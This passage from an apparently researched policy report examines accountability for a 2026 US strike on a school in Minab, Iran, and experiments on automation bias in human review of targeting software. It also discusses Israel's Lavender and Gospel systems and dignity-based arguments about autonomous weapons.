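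The rules on precautions fit the school case better because they apply to planning. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify targets and take constant care to spare civilians. Article 52 requires them to presume, in case of doubt, that a school is not in military use. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Just Security notes that these duties are widely recognised as customary law.

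What is feasible depends on the time, information and staff available. A soldier under fire may have seconds to decide, but US intelligence had years to recheck a fixed building in Minab. Just Security therefore concludes that relying on the old entry was hard to reconcile with the duty to verify, whether or not anyone committed a crime.

According to its account, the school's principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first missile hit, and the second missile struck that room. If the attackers had programmed all the missiles in advance, perhaps nobody could have reconsidered, which would raise a separate question about constant care. The number of missiles is uncertain, since Just Security counts three and the Los Angeles Times two.

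Attackers must verify a target even when they have good estimates of civilian harm. If software estimates that a supposed barracks is empty, an attack on it may look proportionate, and the calculation may be otherwise correct, even though the building is actually a school. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2025) argues that attackers must therefore exhaust their precautions before and during any assessment of proportionality.

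Speed makes these duties harder to meet. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports that American forces engaged about 5,000 targets in 96 hours and hope to generate up to 1,000 an hour. If checking a target takes half an hour, 26 people on duty at any time could have kept up with the first pace, while the second would require 500. Staff could also have checked fixed targets before the war. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former intelligence analyst's claim that many records went years without review, although internal rules required a fresh check every three to five years. An army that buys faster software and cuts the staff who check its output has created much of its own time pressure, and should not be able to use it as an excuse.

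Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty clearly covers a new missile, but it is unsettled whether it covers software that shows people where to aim the missile.

The case for including software in Article 36 reviews is that it can determine what an army attacks, and can make unlawful attacks more likely even if every missile works perfectly. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI state that humanitarian law applies to all means and methods of warfare, including the use of AI. That wording suggests a broad reading of Article 36 but does not settle what it covers. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, compared autonomous weapons with decision-support systems for targeting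 because governments need to work out how their policies should deal with both.

Those who favour a narrow reading can object that armies use software for almost everything, and lawyers cannot review every map and spreadsheet as they would a weapon. A sensible limit would be to review only software that nominates, ranks or describes targets. Lawyers would need to repeat the review after major changes, since a system that passed with one language model may behave differently with another. Even a careful review might not have saved the school, because software that is safe with current data can become dangerous when nobody maintains the database.

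### Why cases are hard to prove

A state is usually the first to investigate its own armed forces. Customary law requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, as do the US military's own rules. But the state also controls the evidence and decides how much to publish. In July, members of Congress called for the Pentagon to release its findings on the school strike in Minab, Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Two months later, the Los Angeles Times reported that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, yet the Pentagon said the incident was still under investigation.

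The UN mission offered an outside check, but the United States did not answer its requests for information. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission also cannot bring criminal cases. A government can therefore withhold the evidence that would show who knew what and benefit from the resulting uncertainty.

AI adds to the difficulty. Bo points out that even internal investigators may be unable to reconstruct why an opaque model made a recommendation. Woodcock and Dorsey note that when a platform combines many sources, it is harder to trace what information was available and what information people ignored. These problems differ because a court may not need to know how a neural network works. In the school case, it would mostly need to know how old the entry was, whether the screen showed its age, who could have corrected it and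 how long the officer had to check. The court could learn this from ordinary records if someone kept them.

Suppliers also fall largely outside these legal routes. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts said that the government was primarily responsible for data quality, but that users often came to rely on such tools in ways the contracts did not reflect. Data may go unchecked if the officer expects the software to check it and the supplier expects the officer to do so.

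A supplier's engineers are not in the chain of command, and the ICC can try individuals but not companies. Victims could try suing the company in a national court, but a 1988 US Supreme Court ruling protects military contractors from many claims over designs that the government approved, provided the contractors disclosed the dangers they knew about. The state remains responsible for its own part, since an army that buys a target list still decides whether to attack.

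### Proposed repairs

Crootof's main proposal is a system of "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligent driving, for which the victim can claim compensation without anyone going to prison. Her 2016 article proposed holding states accountable for serious violations of humanitarian law involving autonomous weapons. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) extended the idea to lawful acts, because people who lose their homes or families in a lawful attack currently have no right to compensation.

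In the school case, the families would have to prove that the strike caused their loss, but not what the officer knew. The state would have to pay even if her mistake was reasonable. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) prefers a permanent system to special bodies such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, which help only the victims of particular, politically prominent wars.

Payments could also give states a reason to prevent mistakes. Suppose a strike on a school would cost a government $12 million in compensation, and spending $2 million to recheck old targets would lower the chance of such a strike from 30% to 5%. The check would save $3 million in expected compensation, so it would be worth the money even to a government that cared only about its budget.

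Under a system of war torts, a rich state might treat compensation as the price of continuing as before, and the states that fight most wars have little reason to join. It would also be hard to prove who caused a death when several armies were bombing the same city. Abraham, in *Frameworks for Accountability*, supports using ideas from domestic tort law but warns against copying them without allowing for the unusual features of war. War torts would most help families whose claims now fail because nobody broke the law, though those families would still need another way to find out why anyone chose to attack a particular building.

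Compulsory logs could help with that. Bo suggests better records of decisions, including tamper-resistant audit trails. In the school case, a useful log would contain the source and date of the entry, the software version, any warnings, and how long the officer looked at the target. But a log that covered only the targeting platform would miss the analyst's remarks from 2019, which were in another system. The log would also need an independent custodian so that a court could see it.

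Developers could have duties too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* welcomes Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, a formal letter of Church teaching, as an opportunity to revisit what AI developers owe to others. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should already identify and address the harm they may cause, but the principles are not binding. A government could go further by requiring suppliers to test for known dangers and tell users plainly what the software does not check.

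Such a duty seems technically feasible. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some. In March, Bo wrote that she believed such platforms could already flag old data, in which case the failure was partly due to how the system was configured. Later reports suggest that the checks were weaker than she assumed, or that staff never switched them on.

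### Whether existing law is enough

Minab is a strong example for those who think existing law can cope with AI. A commander already has to verify a target, whether the mistaken information comes from an algorithm or a paper map. Just Security finds a violation under existing rules and insists that no one can delegate the legal responsibility for verification to an algorithm. Some scholars also expect the law to adapt. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, published by GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, finds that the law of targeting is already evolving in response to AI.

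That evolution could also leave civilians with less protection. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that standards may gradually weaken as states accept reduced human judgment and treat probabilities as legal assessments. Woodcock and Dorsey explain how this could happen without a change in the law's wording. Precautions must be feasible, and courts judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done. If every army comes to approve targets within seconds, a quick glance at a screen may start to look reasonable. Defenders of existing law need a way to prevent this, such as minimum times and staffing for checks, because the terms "reasonable" and "feasible" set no fixed minimum.

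Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons, partly because it expects those weapons to erode accountability. But such a treaty might not cover the school case, in which an officer approved the target. Dorsey and Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, therefore urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons to the software that helps people choose what to attack.

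## Whether human review works in practice

Armies that use targeting software usually promise that a person will review each recommendation before anyone acts on it. Whether that person catches mistakes depends heavily on how much time and information they have. In an experiment with future US Army officers and members of the public, participants who could check the answer followed an AI's wrong advice in fewer than one in five cases. Officials and journalists have described much worse conditions for review in Gaza and Iran. In Iran, a school identified as a military base passed every stage of review.

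### How review fails

Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. Too much trust, called automation bias, can lead a reviewer to act on a bad recommendation or to miss a danger because the software gave no warning. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the *USS Vincennes* as an example. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

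Reliable software can make automation bias worse. In a 2016 review of the research, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a system makes 200 recommendations in a shift and 98% are right, the reviewer has only four mistakes to find, and after a few weeks checking may feel pointless. A system that was wrong half the time would keep its reviewer alert but would be too unreliable to use.

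A reviewer who checks all 200 of those recommendations in an eight-hour shift, without a break, has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. If a proper check takes half an hour, one person can do 16 in a shift, and the army needs 13 reviewers.

A single reviewer could instead spend one minute on each of 190 recommendations and 29 minutes on each of the ten that look most doubtful. This is sensible if the mistaken recommendations look doubtful. The entry for the school in Minab may not have looked doubtful, because it listed a Revolutionary Guard facility and the land had once been part of one.

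More reviewers help only if they don't all make the same mistake. If two people each miss 20% of errors and work independently from different sources, both will miss only 4%. If they rely on the same outdated database, neither is likely to notice its errors.

Some reviewers see a problem but have no practical power to refuse. They may lack the authority to stop an attack, or a superior may have told them to accept the system's output. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias, because the fault lies with the commanders who set the procedure. Training might make reviewers more sceptical, but it won't help much if their orders prevent them from acting on their doubts.

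### Experiments on automation bias

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults to identify aircraft with the help of an adviser. The participants came from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and from cities in China and Russia. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports that people with the least AI background were slightly averse to AI advice. Those with a little knowledge were most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. But only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the study included few experts. It also took place before most people had used a language model.

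In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then five easier rounds and five harder ones, with either seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft.

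In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. In the rest, they received no advice. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also varied at random whether the advice was right. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, because the pictures in those rounds showed enough for participants to check the answer themselves.

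| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers in practice** | 52% | 77% |
| **Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds analysed** | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| **Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong** | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| **Changed answer after advice from a tested adviser** | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| **Changed answer after advice from an adviser still in testing** | 11.4% | 4.6% |

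The estimates in the third row adjust for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Their 95% confidence intervals, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, do not overlap. The cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was, but not to whether it was an AI or a person. The public hardly responded to either.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. The 45% figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. They say they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they count 516. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce only about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. If rounds with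 agreement were included, someone who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected the AI's advice.

The experiment can't prove that West Point's training in AI and in making decisions under pressure caused the cadets' better results, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, while the public's practice score was little better than guessing. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, and the statistical model has no variable for country. In that model, AI background had no detectable effect, which counts against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. Selection, general military training or greater effort could also explain the gap.

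Reviewing targets in a war is harder than this task. The participants did ten rounds rather than hundreds, nobody died if they were wrong, and no superior was waiting for an answer. They could also check the advice against the picture, while a reviewer with an old database entry may have no independent way to check it. The experiment could not measure the form of automation bias in which people overlook something because the software gave no warning.

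Wrong advice can also sway experienced professionals. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so only about 20% of the time, and the most experienced did so 46% of the time. The radiologists had the suggestion while forming their own view, whereas the cadets answered before seeing it. That may be one reason the wrong advice influenced the radiologists so much more, although mammograms are also harder to read.

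Human review can make a good system's results worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task. If this holds for targeting, a reviewer is most useful when she has information that the system lacks.

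### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, said the army approved the system for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 10% were wrong. They said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

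At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Confirming only that a target is a man would not catch any of the men listed by mistake. These figures do not show how many names led to strikes.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, also think early reports that reviewers had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders required.

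If they are right, the main problem was that commanders had decided how many mistakes to accept and officers were applying that decision, not that reviewers were careless. This would make it clearer who was responsible, but it would not protect the people on the list by mistake.

Gospel, another Israeli system, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The military has publicly acknowledged using it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. The military has said that it wants the system's recommendation and the analyst's own identification to match completely. A complete match would be reassuring only if the analysts worked independently, because analysts who approved every recommendation would produce the same result.

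Israel has investigated some mistaken strikes. After its drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024, the army blamed misidentification and breaches of its own rules, and dismissed two officers. But no public inquiry appears to have examined the records that could show how long officers spent reviewing the names Lavender generated and how often they rejected one.

### The war against Iran

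More is known about the school strike in Minab, though many details come from unnamed officials. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that members of Congress quickly asked whether a human had verified the target. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other software had caused the mistake. It added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not itself create targets.

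Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said that AI helps his staff process large amounts of information and that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* cites this statement and finds that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

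| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US forces hit the school | An initial US military inquiry and a UN mission | Very likely, but the administration has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| Central Command used AI to process information faster | Admiral Cooper | Confirmed on the record |
| The school went through Maven as a Revolutionary Guard site | Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry | Reported, but the Pentagon has not published its findings |
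| Some staff relied too much on Maven | The same officials | Reported; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| An AI system decided by itself to attack the school | No official cited here | Not established |

Cooper could be right about human authority even if the officials are right about the failure. The officials told Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times carried, that the site went through the usual stages of assessment, which have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven now comes between the original intelligence and the later reviews. By the end of these stages, the site was a recommended target for the first day of the war. Each reviewer may have assumed from the earlier approvals that someone else had checked the building.

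The reviewers also had poor information. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* recounts a *New York Times* finding that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with commercial images from 2018, which already showed a football pitch and painted walls. The Pentagon's report may explain which images the staff saw.

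The UN mission describes a different mistake. According to The Straits Times, it found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that placed a senior Iranian commander at the site. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* adds that the mission considered the school building the intended point of impact, and that the White House and State Department rejected the mission's report. Both accounts could be true, but they call for different checks. A recent photograph could have shown that the building was a school, but probably not whether a commander was inside.

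A civilian-harm team might have noticed the problem. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut such teams across the Pentagon by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Officials told Bloomberg that the one-person team left at Central Command had no part in planning the attack. The team's reviews had become routine in recent years but were never compulsory, and it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, cites current and former officials who think the wider programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. Their opinion is informed, but nobody has measured the effect.

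The official inquiry has moved slowly. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of its intelligence. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff they planned to hold back the main report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also calls for its release. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops* says that Democrats have signalled that they will investigate the handling of the war themselves once they control both houses in 2027.

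### The case for using the software

People make deadly targeting mistakes without AI, and software might have prevented the one behind the school strike in Minab, Iran. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) argues that analysts failed to notice changes in satellite images or to record public information about the school. An internet search might have turned up that information, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. The military also has computer-vision tools that compare images pixel by pixel. Staff normally use them when a reviewer notices something odd, but it is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab.

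This is a good argument for running the comparison on every fixed target. A computer can check thousands of old images without the lapses that boredom causes in people, and a false alarm would take an analyst only a few minutes to dismiss. Since the strike, Palantir has added checks to Maven that look for inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence, and they have reportedly caught some. But no published figures show how many mistakes the checks find or miss, or whether fewer civilians have died as a result.

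In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, including seven children. American forces had followed the aid worker's white Toyota for about eight hours because they thought he was planning an attack. A US Air Force inquiry blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found that a child had been visible on video two minutes before the launch. The forces had much more time than Lavender's reviewers reportedly had, but they kept interpreting what they saw to fit their original suspicion.

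Software is not always better than people at recognising objects, however. Livingstone puts Maven's reported accuracy at roughly 60%, while soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, according to figures Bloomberg published in 2024. Newer models may do better, and recognising a tank is a different task from noticing that a barracks has become a school. An army would have to test each tool on its intended task.

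Faster targeting software could protect civilians if armies used the time it saved for checking. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the 18th Airborne Corps, in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. An army could assign some of the staff this frees to look for mistakes. Before the attack on Iran, the United States instead combined faster software with fewer staff working to limit civilian harm and a demand that the first day of the attack be overwhelming.

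Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he believes have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, but he accepts that automation could also produce deadly errors on a large scale. The comparison has a weakness, because faster targeting lets an army attack many more places, whereas a safer car does not usually make its owner drive ten times as far.

### When review is a real decision

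A reviewer needs enough time to reach a different conclusion from the machine's. An army can provide that time by limiting how many recommendations each person handles, so that a commander who wants to attack more targets has to find more reviewers or start earlier. Incoming missiles arrive too quickly for this kind of review, so people have to decide beforehand when a defence system may fire.

Reviewers also need information that did not come from the system they are checking. If they see only a label, a score and the data behind them, they can check whether the recommendation follows from the data, but not whether the data are true. For a building, independent information could be a recent photograph, a local map or the view of someone who knows the area. It would probably also help if reviewers recorded their own conclusion before seeing the system's, as the cadets did.

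Reviewers need to know how often a particular system fails, in what conditions, and what it does not check, which a general course on AI is unlikely to teach them. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and nobody seems to have corrected them in time. Once a system is in use, a high approval rate could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking its output. Armies could test whether reviewers are paying attention by slipping known mistakes into their work, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. If reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted mistakes, that would be some evidence that they are.

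The authority to refuse must include the power to stop an attack. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab recorded them, but the site stayed on the list. After the Kabul strike, the Air Force inquiry recommended measures against confirmation bias, such as assigning someone to challenge the team's assumptions. That person needs to be present before the strike, and an objection should suspend the strike until a named officer has answered it in writing.

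Reviewers must also be able to refuse a target without harming their careers. Commanders have good reason to fear missing a real threat. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. An officer who rejects a target that later turns out to be a launch site may have to defend that decision, while one who approves a bad target can blame the software and everyone else who approved it. Armies could reduce this imbalance by not judging reviewers on how many targets they approve, and by requiring a short written reason for every approval and refusal.

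## What human dignity forbids and requires

Some people think it is wrong for software to select a human being to be killed even when it makes no mistake, and they would not be satisfied by careful reviewers who can catch many of a targeting system's errors. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) uses the ICRC's distinction between objections that depend on the limits of technology and objections that would remain however good the technology became. The dignity objection is of the second kind, but dignity is hard to define because people who agree that everyone has it may mean different things by it.

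### Where dignity comes from

For Immanuel Kant, anything with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, while a person has dignity and so has no equivalent. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he concluded that we must never treat people merely as means. This allows a passenger to use a taxi driver to get home, because the passenger also respects the driver by paying the fare and leaving him free to refuse the trip, but it forbids forcing him to drive.

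Kant's rule against using people merely as means is hard to apply to war. A soldier who shoots an attacker is stopping him rather than using him. Bombing a city to frighten its government into surrender breaks the rule much more clearly, because the bombers use the deaths of civilians to put pressure on the government. A Kantian who objects to autonomous weapons therefore has to show more than that a machine did the killing.

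In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron points out that dignity used to belong to people of high rank, who could insist on privileges that others lacked. He argues that modern law has given everyone that high rank. When a court lets a defendant speak and answers his arguments, it treats him as someone with a view of his own. On this account, dignity includes specific entitlements, such as a hearing and a reason for the decision.

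Jews and Christians traditionally ground dignity in the belief that God made human beings in his image. On this view, a person's worth does not depend on intelligence, usefulness or good behaviour, so the account easily covers newborn babies and people with severe dementia. Kant's account covers them less easily because it emphasises reason. People who do not believe in God need another basis for dignity.

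The founders of the United Nations affirmed human dignity without choosing between these accounts. The preamble to the UN Charter (1945) affirms faith in "the dignity and worth of the human person", and Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) states that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled someone remarking at the time that they all agreed on the rights, provided nobody asked them why. Leaving the reasons open made agreement possible but gave little guidance on technologies that nobody had thought of.

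### The German ruling on hijacked airliners

In 2005, Germany adopted a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down that power in February 2006, partly because the constitution did not allow the armed forces to be used in this way and partly because the power violated human dignity.

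Suppose hijackers are flying a plane with 100 passengers towards a full stadium. If nobody stops them, the passengers will die along with perhaps 5,000 spectators. Shooting the plane down would shorten the passengers' lives by a few minutes and save everyone in the stadium. The court held that the state still may not shoot the plane down, because that would treat innocent people as mere objects in an operation to save others.

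The judges rejected several arguments against this conclusion. They held that a life with only minutes left deserves the same protection as any other, and that passengers do not consent to being shot down by boarding a plane. They also doubted that officials could know what was happening on board within the few minutes available. But the judges allowed the state to shoot down a plane carrying only the attackers. Those people chose the attack and could end the danger by giving up, so holding them to the consequences treats them as responsible for their own actions.

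Like the ban on preventive strikes, the passengers' dignity therefore rules out an option before anyone compares the numbers. A strict consequentialist will find this perverse, since the spectators have dignity too. The court answered that the state must protect the spectators, but only by means the constitution allows.

The ruling also weakens the idea that having a human make the decision is enough to respect dignity. The order would have come from a minister with a conscience who was fully aware of the people on board, and it would still have violated their dignity.

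The court was not ruling on war, where the law lets armies cause civilian deaths they foresee, as long as these are not excessive. Its judgment alone therefore cannot justify a ban on autonomous weapons. But its distinction between hijackers and passengers is useful for judging targeting systems, because the distinction depends on whether the state is responding to something a person has chosen to do.

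### Reducing people to data

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would turn human lives into numerical values and so reduce their targets to objects, according to Symons, in *Banning killer robots*. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine can respond to people only through measurements, such as their shape, heat or movements.
2. A machine that selects people to kill treats those measurements as all that matters about them.
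3. A person's worth is not something that anyone can measure.
4. Selecting people to kill in this way therefore denies their worth, even if the measurements are accurate.

Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* applies this argument to policy. The campaign wants to ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people. The ban would still allow some autonomous weapons that attack only objects.

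The second step is the weakest. Soldiers also shoot at shapes, and the law lets them kill an enemy because of his uniform without knowing anything else about him. A ban limited to weapons that target people would also still allow a Harpy to strike a radar and perhaps kill its crew, who do not appear in the weapon's data. Leaving people out of the data does not obviously show them more respect than including them.

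The argument is more persuasive when data replace evidence of what a person has done. Lavender's reported inputs include how often someone moves house. A man who moves because bombs keep destroying his home could score the same as one who moves to avoid capture. If an army kills him because of that score, it is not responding to any choice he made. But an analyst with a card index could choose targets the same way, so the objection is to a method that long predates AI, although AI makes it possible to apply that method to a whole population.

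### Nobody recognises the victim

A second argument concerns who decides to kill. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, describes automating lethal decisions as dehumanising. Asaro holds that individuals and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined, in each case, that doing so is morally and legally legitimate. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made a similar case to the Human Rights Council in 2013, arguing that a human being should deliberate before another is killed.

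Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, looks for the basis of this idea in just war theory. He draws on Thomas Nagel's 1972 view that even enemies stand in a relationship with one another. I may attack you as a soldier, but only because of something about you that justifies the attack, and I should in principle be able to explain that reason to you. An autonomous weapon seems to break this relationship because no person picks the target.

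Ariadna Pop and Daniel Lim both question whether human soldiers recognise their victims either. A gun crew shelling a hillside 20 kilometres away sees nobody. Lim adds that soldiers may lack the relevant feelings or fail to act on them, and that emotion can make them treat enemies worse. Amanda Sharkey (2018) concludes that autonomous weapons can offend dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and that opponents should not rely on dignity alone.

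In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, two of the three philosophers who compared a machine to a hateful soldier, reject Sparrow's argument. They call the moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted weapons illusory. They think that if an army is morally permitted to send soldiers, and a machine would kill fewer civilians, sending the machine is consistent with respect for people.

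Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer defend the dignity argument in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019). They advise campaigners to put it first, because better sensors could eventually overcome the objection that such weapons can't tell civilians from soldiers. In their view, the process violates dignity, because a machine turns a person into a data point and then kills on that basis. A shell doesn't do this, because it doesn't select its target. Mines are a poor counterexample to the dignity argument, because most countries have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, although mainly because of the harm mines do to civilians.

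Artillery remains a problem for this reply. A commander who orders artillery fire chooses a place and a moment and can explain why, and a commander who launches an autonomous weapon also chooses a place and a period. She may know a great deal about who is there if the weapon will search one valley for ten minutes while she watches, but almost nothing if it will search a province for a month. The argument from recognition therefore gives good reasons to limit the area, the time and the types of target, but it does not show that every such weapon is wrong. A rule requiring a human decision in every case might also forbid some ordinary artillery.

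Sparrow also argues that killing by robot can be disrespectful because of how people understand it. Mutilating a corpse hurts nobody, yet almost everyone sees it as an insult to the dead person. Similarly, if people see death by robot as extermination, sending the robot expresses contempt, whatever the commander feels. But such meanings can change, and if people got used to these weapons, using them would no longer be disrespectful on this argument.

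### Mercy

In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had an enemy soldier in his sights and did not fire, because the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law allowed him to shoot. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues that compassion lets people spare someone even when killing would be permissible. A machine that attacks everything matching its target description cannot spare someone out of compassion.

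Mercy is fragile. In the First World War, the poet Robert Graves saw a German soldier bathing and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German dead. Soldiers who can show mercy can also be cruel, and nobody has measured whether mercy saves more people than cruelty kills. An engineer could also program a weapon to spare anyone who is undressed or unarmed. A man spared this way would be just as glad to be alive as one spared by a soldier, but the engineer would have had to anticipate his situation.

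Defenders of the argument can reply that the chance to appeal to another person matters, even if the appeal often fails. A wounded soldier can plead with the man standing over him. Losing that chance is a real loss when soldiers meet face to face, but a submarine crew had no such chance even before autonomous weapons existed. The argument therefore applies best to patrols, checkpoints and the occupation of towns, where a soldier can still realistically refuse to shoot.

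### What happens to the people who delegate

*Crimes of Dispassion* examines how autonomous violence affects those who use it as well as its targets. It argues that people kill more easily when an authority has approved the killing, when killing has become routine and when the victims no longer seem fully human. It also argues that autonomous weapons reinforce all three conditions and weaken the moral restraints on violence.

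The officer who clicked "accept, accept, accept" looks like an example of such routine, although he was using decision support. But killing can be hard even from a distance. In 2014, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported that about 4% of the US Air Force drone operators they surveyed had significant symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Many operators watch the same person for days before an attack and then see the results. An autonomous weapon might spare its users that experience and so make them less reluctant to kill.

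This is the only one of the four arguments that researchers could test directly. They could follow officers who use different systems and compare how often the officers refuse a target, or how accurately they remember the civilian harm they caused. Without such studies, the claim is plausible but unproven. It still has an advantage over the others because it doesn't depend on what the victim would prefer.

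### Is dignity too vague?

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity "a useless concept" in a 2003 editorial. She argued that in medicine it means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. In *The Stupidity of Dignity* (2008), the psychologist Steven Pinker added that ideas of what is dignified differ between cultures and that people willingly give up some dignity for other benefits, as they do in a medical examination.

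Pinker's example concerns embarrassment more than equal worth, since a patient in an undignified position is still worth as much as the doctor. Macklin's objection is stronger, because opponents in debates such as the one over assisted dying often both appeal to dignity. But the law also uses "excessive" and "reasonable", and courts give those words meaning by deciding cases, as the German judges did with dignity.

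Anyone who appeals to dignity can meet Macklin's challenge by describing the wrong without using the word. The four arguments mostly pass this test. For example, one can object that an army killed a man for moving house, or that nobody considered whether he had to die, without mentioning dignity. But an engineer told only that "this weapon violates human dignity" would not know what to change.

### If the victims would prefer the machine

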